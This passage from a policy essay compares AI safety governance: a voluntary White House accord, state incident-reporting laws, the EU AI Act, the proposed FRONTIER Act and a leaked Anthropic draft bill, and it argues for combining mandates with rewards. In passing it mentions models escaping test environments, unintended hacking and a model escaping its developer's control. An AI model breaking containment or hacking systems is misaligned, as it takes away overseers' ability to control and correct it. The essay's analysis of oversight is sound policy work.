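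The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a recent example of an agreement under a weak threat. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control: companies should monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and give an independent board committee responsibility for getting problems fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

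These measures are sensible, but the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and states no penalty for companies that ignore it. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Parts of the accord may not have changed the companies' plans, since Anthropic had already promised to give outside evaluators deep access.

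The companies had little reason to fear a federal law. Two weeks earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had described a Congress without a consensus and a president opposed to regulation. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate than before, but unlikely to act quickly. The accord mentions possible future laws, so some threat of legislation remains.

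A weak agreement can also make a law less likely. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said the accord showed that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start." If Congress agrees with Sacks, λ falls, and the companies have less reason to keep their promises. There is no sign yet that this has happened, and lawmakers and companies were still circulating new federal proposals in October.

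### Binding duties in the states and Europe

No US federal law clearly requires developers to report that a model has broken out of its test environment, so Fischer and Presta say developers' current duties in the US come mostly from state law. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, shorten the usual deadline to 72 hours. The states also require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and Illinois will add yearly independent audits in 2028.

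California's and New York's AI safety laws apply even to a developer that would refuse a reward, but their penalties are small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation. A $1 million fine will not deter a developer that saves $70 million by skipping a safety program. The laws also let developers decide much of what goes into a safety framework. They are better at making companies disclose what they do than at making them do more.

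The EU's AI Act is more demanding. Developers of the most advanced models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue. A developer with $14 billion in revenue could be fined up to $420 million, so even a one in six chance of the full fine would add an expected cost of $70 million, enough to close the $70 million gap.

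A large fine deters only if the developer has clearly broken a rule, and the Act's first enforcement test shows how uncertain that can be. The EU's AI Office is investigating OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face hack, but OpenAI may not have had a legal duty to report it. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property, and the hack arguably caused none of them. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance isn't binding.

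### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office (2026) describes three groups of developers. Each group in the table also has the duties of the group above it.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has started or finished training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks; report critical incidents |
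| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Follow and publish a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier for ongoing assessment |

Breaking these rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day. A single violation that lasted all year could cost up to $365 million, enough to deter even the third developer in the example if regulators reliably imposed the full penalty.

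A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The secretary could then restrict or suspend the model, at first for up to 45 days. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats a catastrophic risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits exceed the expected harm. Taken literally, this rule could allow a model with $100 billion in expected benefits despite a 10% chance of its causing $500 billion in damage. The bill also lets officials raise the thresholds for computing power and spending but not lower them. Because training is becoming more efficient, a developer may eventually be able to build a dangerous model below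 those thresholds.

The bill would also replace state rules on the same subjects, so any gap in the federal version would matter more. Its sponsors want one national standard, and Representative Scott Franklin said the bill targets "only the handful of companies" with the most powerful models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

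After the Hugging Face hack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The last action LegiScan lists for the bill is its referral to two House committees on July 23 (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

### Anthropic's leaked draft

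In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would require outside evaluators and override some state laws. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court.

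Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or decide what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how blocking it might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He also thinks the draft could make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now, because it would prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending them over catastrophic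 risks.

Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved, since the Defense Department punished it that year in a way one federal court found illegal. But the FRONTIER Act also gives developers a hearing and an appeal. The main difference is that the FRONTIER Act would let officials act first, while Anthropic's draft would make them wait for a court. Even a few days' delay could matter if a model is already escaping its developer's control.

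Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and the risks of automating AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft's language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections.

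### Combining rewards with requirements

A government could combine the two approaches by requiring minimum safeguards from every developer and rewarding those that do more. In the example with three developers, a mandate cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe to 0.3%. If the government then offers a reward for an extra safeguard that halves a developer's remaining risk, and two developers accept, the total chance falls to 0.2%. If the third accepts too, it falls to 0.15%. The third developer's refusal matters much less than it would under rewards alone, because the mandate has already removed most of its risk.

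A binding minimum also keeps the government from paying for work that every developer has to do. The minimum should cover measures that outsiders can check today, such as protecting model files, reporting incidents and testing for known dangers before release. Rewards suit work that officials can't yet specify, including research into new safety methods.

Some rewards could become requirements as methods improve. The government could first fund research on a new test, then reward developers that use it, and finally require it once independent teams get consistent results at a reasonable cost. The FRONTIER Act would provide a way to take the last step by making officials review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year.

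Announcing in advance that a requirement will follow the reward would create the credible threat in Segerson and Miceli's model. A developer that expects a requirement in two years loses less by adopting the test now, so the reward can be smaller. But developers may avoid proving that an expensive method works, because their success would lead to a new obligation. Independent researchers should therefore do some of the testing, and the government should reward early adopters enough to make up for the costs of any requirement that results from their success.
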